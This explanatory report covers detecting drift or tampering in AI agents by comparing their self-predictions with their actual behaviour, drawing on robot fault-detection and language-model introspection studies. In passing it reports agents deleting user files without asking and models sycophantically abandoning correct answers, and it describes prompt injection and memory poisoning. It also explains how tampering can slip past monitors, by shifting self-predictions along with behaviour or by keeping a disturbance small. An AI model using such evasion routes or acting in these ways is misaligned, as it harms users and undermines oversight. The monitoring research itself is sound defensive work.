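# Using an AI agent's errors in predicting its own behaviour to detect drift or tampering

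## What is a behavioural prediction error, and what could it reveal?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out over many steps, with little human supervision. It may read email, edit files, run programs or buy things. A behavioural prediction error is the measured difference between a prediction of what such an agent will do and what it then does. The agent can make some of these predictions itself. An operator describes a situation, asks the agent what it would do, and compares the answer with what the agent does when the situation arises. The answer is a self-prediction, which is a model's statement about what it would do, or how often it would do it, made without performing the task.

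If the error stays near one level for months and then grows, the agent may be meeting new kinds of work, its behaviour may have drifted, or someone may have altered it. Engineers have applied similar reasoning to robots, which stop moving as predicted when a part breaks. Nobody appears to have tested the whole scheme on a deployed language-model agent, so the evidence for it comes from experiments on its separate parts.

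### Where an agent can change

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components: a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model, here a large language model, generates text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The harness holds the model's instructions and guardrails, including the system prompt, which is text the operator places before every task. Tools such as an email account let the model act, and the environment determines which files and websites it can reach. The agent runs in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. Many agents also have a memory that carries notes from one task to the next.

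*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) expresses this arrangement in symbols. At step t, the harness assembles a context cₜ from the task history and stored material such as memory and installed skills. The model, with fixed weights θ, then draws its output yₜ from a probability distribution M(yₜ | cₜ; θ). Because the output depends on the context as well as the weights, an agent can start to behave differently even if nobody has changed its weights, and one false note in its memory may be enough to cause this.

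Distribution shift is a change in an agent's inputs while the agent itself stays the same. For example, an agent that has spent months filing invoices might get a photo archive to tidy.

Drift is an unintended change in how the agent behaves, and it can have several causes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models without changing their names and that businesses fine-tune them for special purposes. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and it can alter behaviour on subjects far from those examples. Drift can also build up more slowly through an agent's memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents whose stored experience becomes skewed over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing abnormal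 at any single step. The survey cites a simulation in which behaviour had diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions, but it presents that figure only as an order of magnitude.

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to an agent's weights, instructions, memory, inputs or outputs. Prompt injection needs no access to the system, because the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent with memory switched off because of this risk, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

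Published uses of "tampering" and "drift" vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" only for secret interference with a system's development. The term needs a wider meaning for agents, because an attacker can do harm through a memory file as well as through the weights. "Drift" is used even more loosely. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) reviews one line of work on "task drift" after an agent reads untrusted data, and another on goals that shift with no attacker present. Task drift counts as tampering if someone planted the data.

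### Measuring the error

The general form of the error is e = d(p, b), where p is the predicted behaviour, b is the observed behaviour, and d is a rule for measuring the distance between them.

A hypothetical agent looks after a company's shared drive. In 90% of cases, it asks the user for confirmation before deleting files. That is close to the 91.0% confirmation rate OpenAI measured for ChatGPT agent on actions that called for confirmation, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. This behaviour matters because agents can delete users' files by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 did so while running without protective isolation, through a fault that could wipe an entire home directory.

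For a single yes/no action, d is 0 when prediction and behaviour match and 1 when they differ. Suppose the operator asks whether the agent would seek confirmation before deleting a certain folder. If the agent answers yes but then deletes the folder without asking, e = 1. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) scored self-predictions this way in *Looking Inward*. They described a prompt to a model and asked about a property of its hypothetical response, such as whether the answer would be an even number. Then they gave the model the prompt in a separate context and compared its response with the prediction. They asked about a property because a model told to predict its whole output could simply produce that output and pass the test without predicting anything.

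A single such error is very little evidence about the agent on the shared drive. The agent normally deletes without asking one time in ten, so if it always predicts "yes, I would ask", it will be wrong in 10% of cases even without drift or tampering. It makes more sense to have the agent predict how often it asks and to measure the error as d = |p − b|, where p is the predicted rate and b is the observed rate. If the agent predicts that it asks 97% of the time, and it asked before 180 of 200 logged deletions, the error is |0.97 − 0.90| = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

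With several kinds of situation there are several errors to combine. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compare predicted and measured rates over C conditions and report two averages:

- mean absolute error, (1/C) Σ |pᵢ − bᵢ|
- signed bias, (1/C) Σ (pᵢ − bᵢ)

Bias and absolute error can differ. A prediction that is ten points too high for documents and ten too low for photographs has a bias of zero and an absolute error of ten points. Blandfort and Pawar's main score is a correlation, which shows whether the predictions identify the situations where a behaviour is more frequent. That suits their question about self-knowledge, but it would be a poor alarm on its own. If the agent asked for confirmation 20 points less often in every situation, the correlation with an old set of predictions would not change.

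Some predictors give a probability for each possible action. Their errors can be measured more finely than right or wrong by using log probability, the logarithm of the probability given to the action that occurred. A predictor that gives "asks" a probability of 0.9 scores ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 if the agent asks and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 if it does not, so the unexpected action counts about twenty times as much. Language models compute such probabilities for each piece of text they generate, and interference affects them. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) swapped words in models' output as it was being written and found that surprisal (the negative log probability) rose in all 19 models.

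### Three things to compare

An operator can hold the agent's current behaviour against three different predictions, and much depends on which.

**Comparing the agent's current self-predictions with its current behaviour** requires a way to question the agent and a log of what it does, but no history. This comparison assumes that if the behaviour changes, the self-predictions won't change to match. It also assumes that the questions go to the same system that does the work, because a model questioned without the agent's system prompt and memory is predicting a different system's behaviour.

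An operator can compare an agent's current behaviour with a prediction recorded while the system was still trustworthy and stored where an attacker cannot edit it. This comparison assumes that the agent was sound when it made the prediction and that current situations match those it was asked about. The second assumption fails easily. Suppose the agent asks before deleting an ordinary document 98% of the time and before deleting a temporary file 58% of the time. With four documents to every temporary file, the overall rate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. If temporary files come to make up half the deletions, the rate drops to 78%, and the error in a stored prediction of 97% grows from 7 points to 19, even though the agent has not changed. Separate predictions for the two kinds of file would have avoided this false alarm, as would a probe set, which is a fixed collection of tasks that the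 operator gives the agent repeatedly.

Another way to detect a change is to compare the agent's current behaviour with the forecasts of an outside predictor, which is a separate model or a statistic that forecasts the behaviour without consulting the agent. Binder and colleagues trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour, while Blandfort and Pawar averaged the measured rates of other models in the same situations. The agent's own record from last quarter could also serve as the predictor. This comparison needs behavioural data from the agent or a similar system, and it assumes that the predictor fits this agent and stays fixed. Tampering with the agent's answers about its own behaviour cannot affect the comparison, because it doesn't use them.

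The shared-drive agent made 200 deletions in each of two weeks when nothing had changed. It asked first for 90% of them in week 1 and 93% in week 2.

| Source of the prediction | Week 1: predicted | Week 1: error | Week 2: predicted | Week 2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current self-prediction | 97% | 7 points | 96% | 3 points |
| Stored prediction | 97% | 7 points | 97% | 4 points |
| Outside predictor | 88% | 2 points | 88% | 5 points |

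The self-predictions are deliberately set too high, to reflect a bias that Blandfort and Pawar found. When a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves that was on average 15 points lower than the rate they predicted for AI agents in general. The remaining variation is due to chance. For an agent with a true rate of 90%, the observed rate over 200 deletions will fall between about 86% and 94% in 19 weeks out of 20. An operator who had set an alarm for errors of 4 points by the outside predictor would have spent part of week 2 investigating a false alarm.

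This is why the operator needs a baseline period of trusted operation, in which to measure how large the error normally is and how much it varies. The variation can be considerable. Kaplan put one set of questions twice to each of 40 model configurations, with no change in between, and the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. OpenAI's published figures also vary. When OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator, its web-browsing agent, it reran its confirmation test and reported 94% for the new version and 92% for the old. Two months later, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* reported 92.1% and 90.8% for the same two versions. The test may have changed in the meantime, but the figures changed between documents by nearly as much as they differed between models.

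Two further quantities describe how good an alarm is. The false alarm rate is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed, over a stated period of operation. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Improving one worsens the other. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a monitor detected a change 60 observations after it occurred. A lower threshold would have detected it much sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

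Even good methods are slow to detect small changes. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) simulates a series of measurements whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot, and its algorithm takes around 500 observations to detect the change. For the agent on the shared drive, a drop from 90% to 87% would be about that size. At 200 deletions a week, 500 observations would take two and a half weeks.

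### Why ask the agent, and why doubt the answer

Even if an outside predictor can forecast an agent's behaviour, questioning the agent is attractive because it can cover more situations than behavioural tests. Blandfort and Pawar note that these tests reach only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks with tools and several parties take a lot of resources to stage. Asking a question takes almost no effort, so an operator can ask what the agent would do if it found the only backup of a departed colleague's work in a folder marked for deletion, even if nobody has ever built a test of that situation.

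An error can be measured only once there is behaviour to compare with the prediction, and for an untested situation that means waiting until the agent meets it at work. The operator gains a forecast for that exact case, one that a stored list of questions might have missed. The agent's forecast may or may not be better than one from a different model. Binder and colleagues used this comparison as their test of introspection, which a model passes if it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour.

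The basic objection is that the predictor may have changed together with the behaviour it predicts. Kaplan rules out asking the model for this reason, since the parameters under suspicion also generate the answer. The signed error is s = p − b, where p is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour and b is its actual behaviour. If retraining lowers the agent's confirmation rate and its self-prediction by the same amount, s stays the same and the change goes undetected. A self-model that stays accurate after retraining therefore makes the change harder to detect. Binder and colleagues count it as a success that a model still predicted itself well after they had deliberately altered its behaviour, but a monitor relying on current self-predictions would miss that alteration. Blandfort and Pawar's result is closer to what monitoring requires. After they fine-tuned models on records of the models'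 own behaviour, the models' self-descriptions partly matched their earlier behaviour, because the training had also changed how they behaved.

The objection is weaker when the weights are intact and the problem is a poisoned memory or an injected instruction, because the operator can then run the question on the same weights in a clean context, if one still exists. If the weights have been altered, it is safer to compare behaviour with a stored prediction or an outside predictor, since neither changes when the agent does. However, a stored prediction covers only the situations someone thought to ask about beforehand.

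## Does prediction error reveal faults in robots and simulated agents?

Roboticists have tested prediction error as a sign of change more directly than anyone else. Their predictor is usually a forward model, which takes a robot's current state and the action it is about to perform, and predicts the next state. If sₜ is the state at step t (joint angles and speeds, for example), aₜ is the action and f is the model, the error is

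eₜ = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

Prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted next state and the measured one. A moving robot produces a new error measurement several times a second, so its operator does not have to wait for a rare event such as a file deletion. If a leg snaps, the model still predicts the motion of an intact robot, and the error grows.

### Robots that model their own bodies

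*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes an early example, published by Bongard and colleagues in 2006. Their four-legged, starfish-like robot had a self-model, a learned model of its own body. When the self-model's predictions didn't match observations, an algorithm chose test movements, inferred the damage from the results and used the corrected model to find a new way of walking. This let the robot walk again after losing a leg.

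Later self-models learn from cameras. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) built one for a four-legged robot with twelve motors and a single camera aimed at the ground. The model uses five successive images and the next motor command to predict how far the robot will move along and turn about three axes. A second network estimates the robot's actual motion from the images. When the researchers replaced the right hind leg with one whose lower link they had cut in half, the robot veered right, and a large gap opened between predicted and actual motion.

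Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, also identified the kind of fault. Their model predicts which points in space a robot arm occupies at given joint angles. They recorded 7,888 poses of the real arm with five depth cameras, trained the model on 90% of them, and reported accuracy to about 1% of the workspace. In one test they then unplugged a motor, which left one joint stuck at 90°, and in another they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. In both tests, the model's error on the altered arm differed clearly from its error on the original arm in the same pose.

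They told the two changes apart by searching for the joint angles that best explained a single 3D scan. With the motor unplugged, the search gave about 90° for that joint whatever the command had been. With the stick attached, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the arm's shape must have changed.

Images from one ordinary camera can be enough to reveal a fault in a robot. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained a model on 10,000 images of a robot arm and then fitted the arm with a bent link. The camera images no longer matched the ones the model predicted.

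All these researchers knew what they had broken and when. They showed that prediction error rises after damage, but not how often an intact robot would trigger a false alarm. They also retrained their models on the damaged bodies, which took about 8 minutes and 50 examples for Chen and colleagues' arm and 30 minutes of random movement for the four-legged robot. Retraining lowers the error again even though the body is still damaged. An operator who wants to detect any change since installation therefore has to keep the original model, just as they would keep a stored prediction.

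Some damage is easy to detect without a forward model. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a check that flags damage if the tilt of a six-legged robot's body fluctuates by more than 5 degrees for 2 seconds. The check detected the loss of two legs. It would not detect the unplugged motor in Chen and colleagues' robot arm, because the arm's base does not move.

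### World models and sudden changes

Some simulated agents learn a world model, a predictive model of their surroundings. The agent's policy, the rule that chooses its actions, trains largely on imagined experience generated by this model. Developers usually discard the world model after training. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept it running. At every step it predicted the next 16 steps, and they later averaged the absolute differences between these predictions and what happened. They did the same for reward, the score that measures how well the agent is doing.

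In one test, a simulated walking figure moved normally for 500 steps, with a smoothed prediction error of 2 or less. Then the researchers increased gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees, and the error rose each time it fell again.

Another test simulated an actuator failure by tripling the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball in place. The prediction error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the run, when the arm was fetching the ball and nothing was wrong. Any alarm threshold low enough to catch the fault would therefore also have been crossed during normal work. A monitor like this has to compare the error with a baseline from the same phase of the task.

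Domberg and Schildbach also flew a real 600-gram quadcopter around a square and hit it with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked, then returned to its earlier level as the drone rebalanced. An emergency stop at the peak would have grounded a drone that was already recovering. They caution that a model error does not necessarily mean danger or misbehaviour, and that someone who knows the task has to interpret it. They also report that some of the changes they tried were indistinguishable from noise in the average error, and they give no detection or false alarm rates.

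*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) turned the method into an automatic alarm that goes off when the observation error or the reward error is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. When an agent was moved from simulation to a real model car, the observation error surged immediately, giving a little warning before the reward dropped.

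A second test on the same car went less well. With socks on its rear wheels to reduce grip, the car began to spin out in corners. Reward fell by about 20%, but the observation error averaged over all the variables barely changed. The error for one variable, the speed at which the car turned, had a clear peak that the averaging hid. Averaging could also hide a change in the shared-drive agent if it stopped asking before deleting one kind of file and the operator tracked only the average error over everything it did.

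Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, did measure false alarms. Their method requires no hand-set threshold. The world model estimates the current situation from its history and the current image together, and then again from the history alone, from the image alone and from neither. D is the distance between the full estimate and each of the others, and the alarm goes off when

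D(history) > D(neither) − D(image)

In other words, the alarm goes off when the history-based prediction misses by more than the image alone helps.

In unchanged environments, the method's false positive rates were 1% or less, while those of a rival method, which used several predictors and a sequential alarm statistic, averaged about 30%. The detection delay depended heavily on the type of change. When the researchers made the cars in a video game invisible, the method detected the change almost at once. When they increased the damping on a simulated four-legged robot, the average delay was 113 steps, and the scores separated changed from unchanged observations barely better than chance.

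The world model can also flag something that was there all along. In one grid-world task, an agent had always crossed the map from left to right, so it had never seen the back of a door, and the detector flagged that view as a change. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 49% to 91%. A baseline period that leaves out normal but uncommon situations has the same weakness.

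A monitor without a world model can still detect more disturbances than one that watches the reward. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, calculated from outside the agent how much its observations and actions reveal about what happens next. On one simulated body, they detected 89.3% of 168 disturbances, compared with 44.0% using reward. The 89.3% is hard to interpret because they ran no dedicated false alarm test. They counted a disturbance as detected if any of four measures strayed more than three standard deviations from its baseline in any of roughly 700 time windows. If each measure were normally distributed, it would do that in about two of those windows by chance.

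### Slow drift in four simulated bodies

Most of these changes were sudden, but *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied gradual corruption of an agent's observations, such as a fogging camera might cause. Such corruption is a distribution shift, or tampering if someone does it on purpose.

Hong used four bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator (HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). For each, Hong trained an agent for a million steps and fitted a forward model to its movements. Every test run lasted 1,000 steps. The first 300 were the baseline period, after which Hong added an error to the velocity readings that grew by ε per step. Hong tried 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 runs per condition.

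Three families of detector monitored the squared error of the forward model:

- The first smooths the error and measures how many standard deviations it is above the baseline. It fires when this stays over a limit for a set number of consecutive steps.
- The second follows the variance of the error over 50 steps and fires when the variance stays well above its baseline level for five windows in a row.
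- The third does no smoothing. It compares individual errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline errors.

With all three, detection went from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of ε. The table gives the thresholds for the first family. The last column gives each threshold times 700, which is how large the drift would be by the end of a run.

| Body | Normal squared error | Threshold for ε | Drift after 700 steps |
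|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation, but that may be true only for runs of this length. A drift with ε = 0.0002 reaches 0.14 by the end of a 700-step run, but after 7,000 steps it would reach 1.4, which is large enough for many of these detectors. The experiment shows how fast a drift must grow for a detector to catch it within 700 steps, and a slower drift might still be caught later.

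A more accurate forward model did not make the alarm more sensitive. Hopper had by far the lowest normal error but also the highest threshold. For HalfCheetah, larger models reduced the normal error from 0.254 to 0.145, but the threshold did not change. According to Hong, this is because the detectors respond to the error relative to its usual variation, and both shrink together as the model improves. Hong also could not predict the threshold for one body from the others. A formula based on the detector's settings explained 78% to 97% of the variation in threshold within each body, but only 45% across all four. An operator would therefore have to measure each system's sensitivity separately.

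An alarm can also come too late. At ε = 0.05, Hopper fell over an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector fired. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is unstable and falls in about half of its runs even with almost no drift, so the problem is less severe for sturdier machines, and neither HalfCheetah nor Ant had it. But an agent that can delete files or send money may also do irreversible damage in its first few steps after a change.

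For Walker2d, the detectors raised many false alarms, firing in 12–44% of runs, depending on their settings, even with ε at its lowest value. Hong corrects for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate and rescaling, after which all the detectors in the first family give a threshold of about 0.002. The correction is useful to a researcher who can average 80 runs, but an operator with one robot cannot use it to tell whether a single alarm is false. CUSUM, a standard method that accumulates small deviations over time, had false alarm rates above 95% in Hong's tests.

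### Is periodic drift undetectable?

Hong's boldest claim is that no detector of this kind can find periodic drift. In a second set of experiments, the readings drifted by ε·sin(2π·0.01·t), which rises and falls once every 100 steps. Detection rates were close to zero for every body and every value of ε. Hong concludes that the prediction error contains no information about such drift, because positive and negative deviations cancel out.

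However, the linear drift reaches 700 times ε after 700 steps, while the sine drift never exceeds ε. The detectors monitor a squared error, which makes the difference greater still. Averaged over the 700 steps, the square of the linear drift is more than 300,000 times the square of the sine drift.

One of Hong's supporting checks uses HalfCheetah with ε = 0.01. Linear drift raised the power of the error signal to 201.6 times its baseline level, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. But the linear drift grew to 7, while the periodic drift, a sine wave, stayed within 0.01. Even at the lowest threshold in the table, HalfCheetah's linear drift had grown to about 0.2 by the end of the run, so a disturbance of 0.01 would probably have gone unnoticed whatever its shape.

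The cancellation argument also has a problem. Let r be the normal gap between prediction and measurement, and u the part that the disturbance adds. The squared error is then

‖r + u‖² = ‖r‖² + 2r·u + ‖u‖²

If u swings evenly between positive and negative, the middle term can average out to zero, but the last term's average stays above zero because a square is never negative. A large enough periodic disturbance must therefore raise the average error.

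Hong's argument is stronger for the largest sine drift tested. At ε = 0.5, the sine is larger than the slowest linear drifts that the more sensitive detectors caught, so its shape may have helped to hide it. A proper test would give both drifts the same average squared size. To match a linear drift with ε = 0.003, the sine would need an amplitude of about 1.7, more than three times the largest that Hong tried.

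The results for Walker2d are also hard to reconcile. If its detectors fire in 12–44% of runs with practically no drift, they should fire about as often when the drift is a tiny sine wave, but Hong reports almost no detections in that case. Hong may have corrected the sine-wave results for false alarms, or some of the supposed false alarms may have been responses to the linear drift, which reaches 0.07 even at the lowest setting. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who promises to release the code on publication.

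For now, the experiment mostly shows that small disturbances go undetected. An attacker could exploit this by keeping a disturbance small, and would not need to make it periodic.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting a choice

A forward model takes an action as given and predicts its effect on the world, whereas a language model predicting its own behaviour predicts which action it will choose. Suppose someone alters the shared-drive agent so that it no longer asks before deleting. A forward model of the drive would correctly predict that a file disappears when the agent issues the delete command, so the prediction error would be zero even though the agent had stopped asking, which its operator relied on. A forward model would reveal this kind of tampering only if the new actions led to situations the model predicts badly.

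Domberg and Schildbach's 16-step forecasts are closer to self-prediction, because the agent's own policy supplies the imagined actions after the first step. But the same policy also chooses the real actions, so tampering with it could change the forecast and the behaviour together. This is also the basic objection to asking a language model about itself. A copy of the original policy or a model fitted to a language agent's logs could serve as an outside predictor.

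The robot experiments also had the advantage that the fault was separate from the predictor, since cutting a leg in half does not change the self-model. The closest equivalent among language agents is one with intact weights and a poisoned memory. If an attacker has changed the weights, the robot results give little reason to trust the agent's current self-predictions.

The practical lessons about baselines, averaging and delay apply to language agents, but these agents may produce the relevant data far more slowly. Detection after 50 steps was too late for Hopper, and 50 steps would take the shared-drive agent nearly two days.

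## How is a language model made to predict its own behaviour?

A robot's forward model automatically makes a prediction at every step, but a language model predicts its own behaviour only when asked. What the operator can then measure depends on the form of the question. Researchers have used four main forms, which are applied here to the agent on the shared drive.

| Form | Example question | How to score the answer | Main cost |
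|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical question | "If a user told you to delete this folder, would you ask first?" | Right or wrong, against one run of the same task | A run of the task for every question |
| Stated rate | "How often do you ask before deleting a photo?" | Absolute error, against the measured rate | Enough deletions to measure the rate |
| Paired comparison | "Are you more likely to ask before deleting a photo or a temporary file?" | Match between the predicted and measured rankings | Many questions, since each covers only two situations |
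| Prediction from a record | "You asked before 98% of document deletions and 58% of temporary-file deletions. How often do you ask for photos?" | Absolute error, against the measured rate | A trusted record of past behaviour |

### What the questions cost

Asking a model to predict its own behaviour takes little work, but checking the prediction can take hundreds of steps of behaviour. For one set of airline customer-service tasks, Blandfort and Pawar ran each task eight times with up to 40 steps per run, so measuring how often the agent did something on one task could take 320 steps. An operator who already logs the agent's work has the data on common situations, but has to stage the rare ones.

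When a rate comes from only a few runs, chance affects it so much that even a perfect predictor would seem to do badly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach with such noisy data. They simulate pairs of repeat measurements, estimate reliability from the agreement within the pairs, and use its square root as the ceiling. A reliability of 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 0.71, and they discard any set of results with a lower ceiling.

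A stated rate is the most useful answer for an alarm, because the operator can compare it directly with the measured rate. But models often answer that they would never behave badly. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered 0% for every exam subject when asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user insisted on a different one.

A paired comparison avoids this problem, since the model only has to choose between two situations. Blandfort and Pawar swapped the order of the options in half of the runs to cancel out any preference for the first option. The number of questions can grow quickly, though. Comparing every pair of 23 exam subjects in both orders would take 506 questions. The answers also give only a ranking, so, like a correlation, they would miss a change that affected every situation equally.

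Survey researchers also use list experiments to get around people's denial of sensitive behaviour. Some respondents see a list of harmless behaviours, and others see the same list with a sensitive one added. Everyone reports only how many apply to them, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the rate of the sensitive behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on language models with 100 runs per situation. The method used about half of all their prediction calls, and its predictions did not correlate with the models' behaviour.

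The fourth form gives the model measured rates of its own past behaviour. A variant shows it the exact test questions. For an agent's task, this covers only the opening, because the rest depends on what users and tools do. The extra information improves predictions, but a different model given the same record predicted the first model's behaviour better than the first model did. An operator with a good record could therefore give it to an outside predictor instead.

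### Asking about a property of the response

The standard procedure for hypothetical questions comes from Binder and colleagues and has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and record its response. For "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount", the response might be "Fuji".
2. Extract a property of the response, such as its second character, "u".
3. In a separate context, quote the prompt and ask about the property: "Suppose you were asked the following. What would be the second character of your response?"
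4. Compare the answer with the property from step 2.

The first step ran at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. The properties included the first word of the response, whether a number would be even, and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

Asking about a property catches a model that ignores the question and simply responds to the prompt, because it answers "Fuji" instead of "u".

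Binder and colleagues also did not let the models reason in writing before answering. With written reasoning, a model might write down "Fuji" and read off the second letter. An operator building an alarm might accept that, because the aim is a good prediction, however the model arrives at it. But a written rehearsal takes more computation than a one-word answer, and an agent that uses tools would have to invent the tools' replies.

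A model can sometimes score well at predicting its own behaviour by always guessing its most common answer. For example, if it completes 80% of number sequences with an even number, it can score 80% by always predicting "even". Binder and colleagues therefore compare each result with this baseline, and count self-prediction as a failure if it does no better.

### Training a model to predict itself

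Without special training, the models did about as well as this baseline. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct property of that model's own response. The examples came from six datasets and the test used six others, but the properties were the same in both. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its next item in a list of countries, and then be asked the same question about a list of animals.

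On the held-out datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of this rise may reflect learning to answer rather than self-knowledge, because untrained models refused to answer about half of the hypothetical questions and refusals counted as wrong. Even after training, GPT-4o failed to beat the baseline on at least one property, the third word of its response.

The cross-prediction test avoids the problem of refusals because it compares two trained models. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict itself, then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B from the same number and mix of examples. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, so ability alone cannot explain the gap. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama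 70B predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the test, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

More data would probably not have closed the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

These results date from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken all the ones tested. Training Llama 70B to predict itself also slightly changed its behaviour, so the researchers had to train GPT-4o on the behaviour of the changed version. An operator who trains an agent this way would therefore have to measure its baseline after the training.

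An alarm needs predicted rates as well as single answers, and Binder and colleagues tested both. They ran prompts 20 times each at temperature 1, where responses vary, and compared how often each property occurred with how often the model predicted it. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated model will then predict a second letter of "a" 70% of the time.

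The properties were grouped into bands by how often they occurred, and the gaps between predicted and actual frequency in each band were averaged. For Llama 70B, this mean absolute deviation fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 after it. Cross-prediction training lowered it only to 21.3. The drop to 8.7 is surprising because the training examples contained only responses at temperature 0, which don't show how often the model would respond differently.

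The 8.7 figure comes from one dataset and one property, the second letter of the next animal in a list. Self-prediction training had no clear advantage over cross-prediction training on two questions an operator is more likely to care about: which of several options Llama 70B would choose, and whether its choice would fit a described ethical stance.

### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may be simulating themselves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass through the network's layers. When the model processes the question about the mountain, its earlier layers might work out the response, "Fuji", and its later layers might then find the second letter. The calibration result fits this idea, since a model that simulated its response might also have access to the less likely alternatives.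 The explanation is still a guess, because the researchers tested only the models' behaviour and did not examine their internal workings.

Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict whether their film review would be positive, what they would name a story's main character, or how long their response would be. Self-simulation would explain why the models failed on long responses. A film review takes many forward passes, each of which depends on the words already written, and the model cannot fit them all into the single pass that begins its answer.

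The same problem is harder for the shared-drive agent, which may open a dozen folders before deciding whether to delete one. The model could not simulate the contents of those folders even with unlimited forward passes, because they come from outside it.

The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether a model would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" Changing a correct answer to please the user is a form of sycophancy. Llama 70B, trained to predict itself, was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama 70B, was right 76.5% of the time. Both were far above the 50% baseline, so both models could predict the behaviour.

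The training also didn't give the models much self-knowledge of other kinds. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o scored 47% before self-prediction training and 48% after it. A control version, trained on similar tasks without self-prediction, scored 49%. The only clear gain was on a task that closely resembled the training. Binder and colleagues accept that their tasks have no practical use as they stand, because anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a short prompt can just run the model on it.

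### Is the advantage only similarity?

Binder and colleagues take Llama 70B's advantage over GPT-4o as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use and an outsider cannot. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Models with similar training tend to behave alike, so a model's answers about behaviour will fit similar models better than different ones. Llama 70B matches itself more closely than GPT-4o does, so it could predict its own behaviour better without privileged access.

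To separate the two explanations, they needed pairs of models that were almost identical. They used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers that had started their training. Their first experiment was about grammar. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in one feature, they calculated each model's direct preference,

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a near-twin.

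A model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than they fitted those of a version with a different random start. The answers did fit similar models better than dissimilar ones, as the similarity explanation predicts. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even with nonsense text that had no correct answer.

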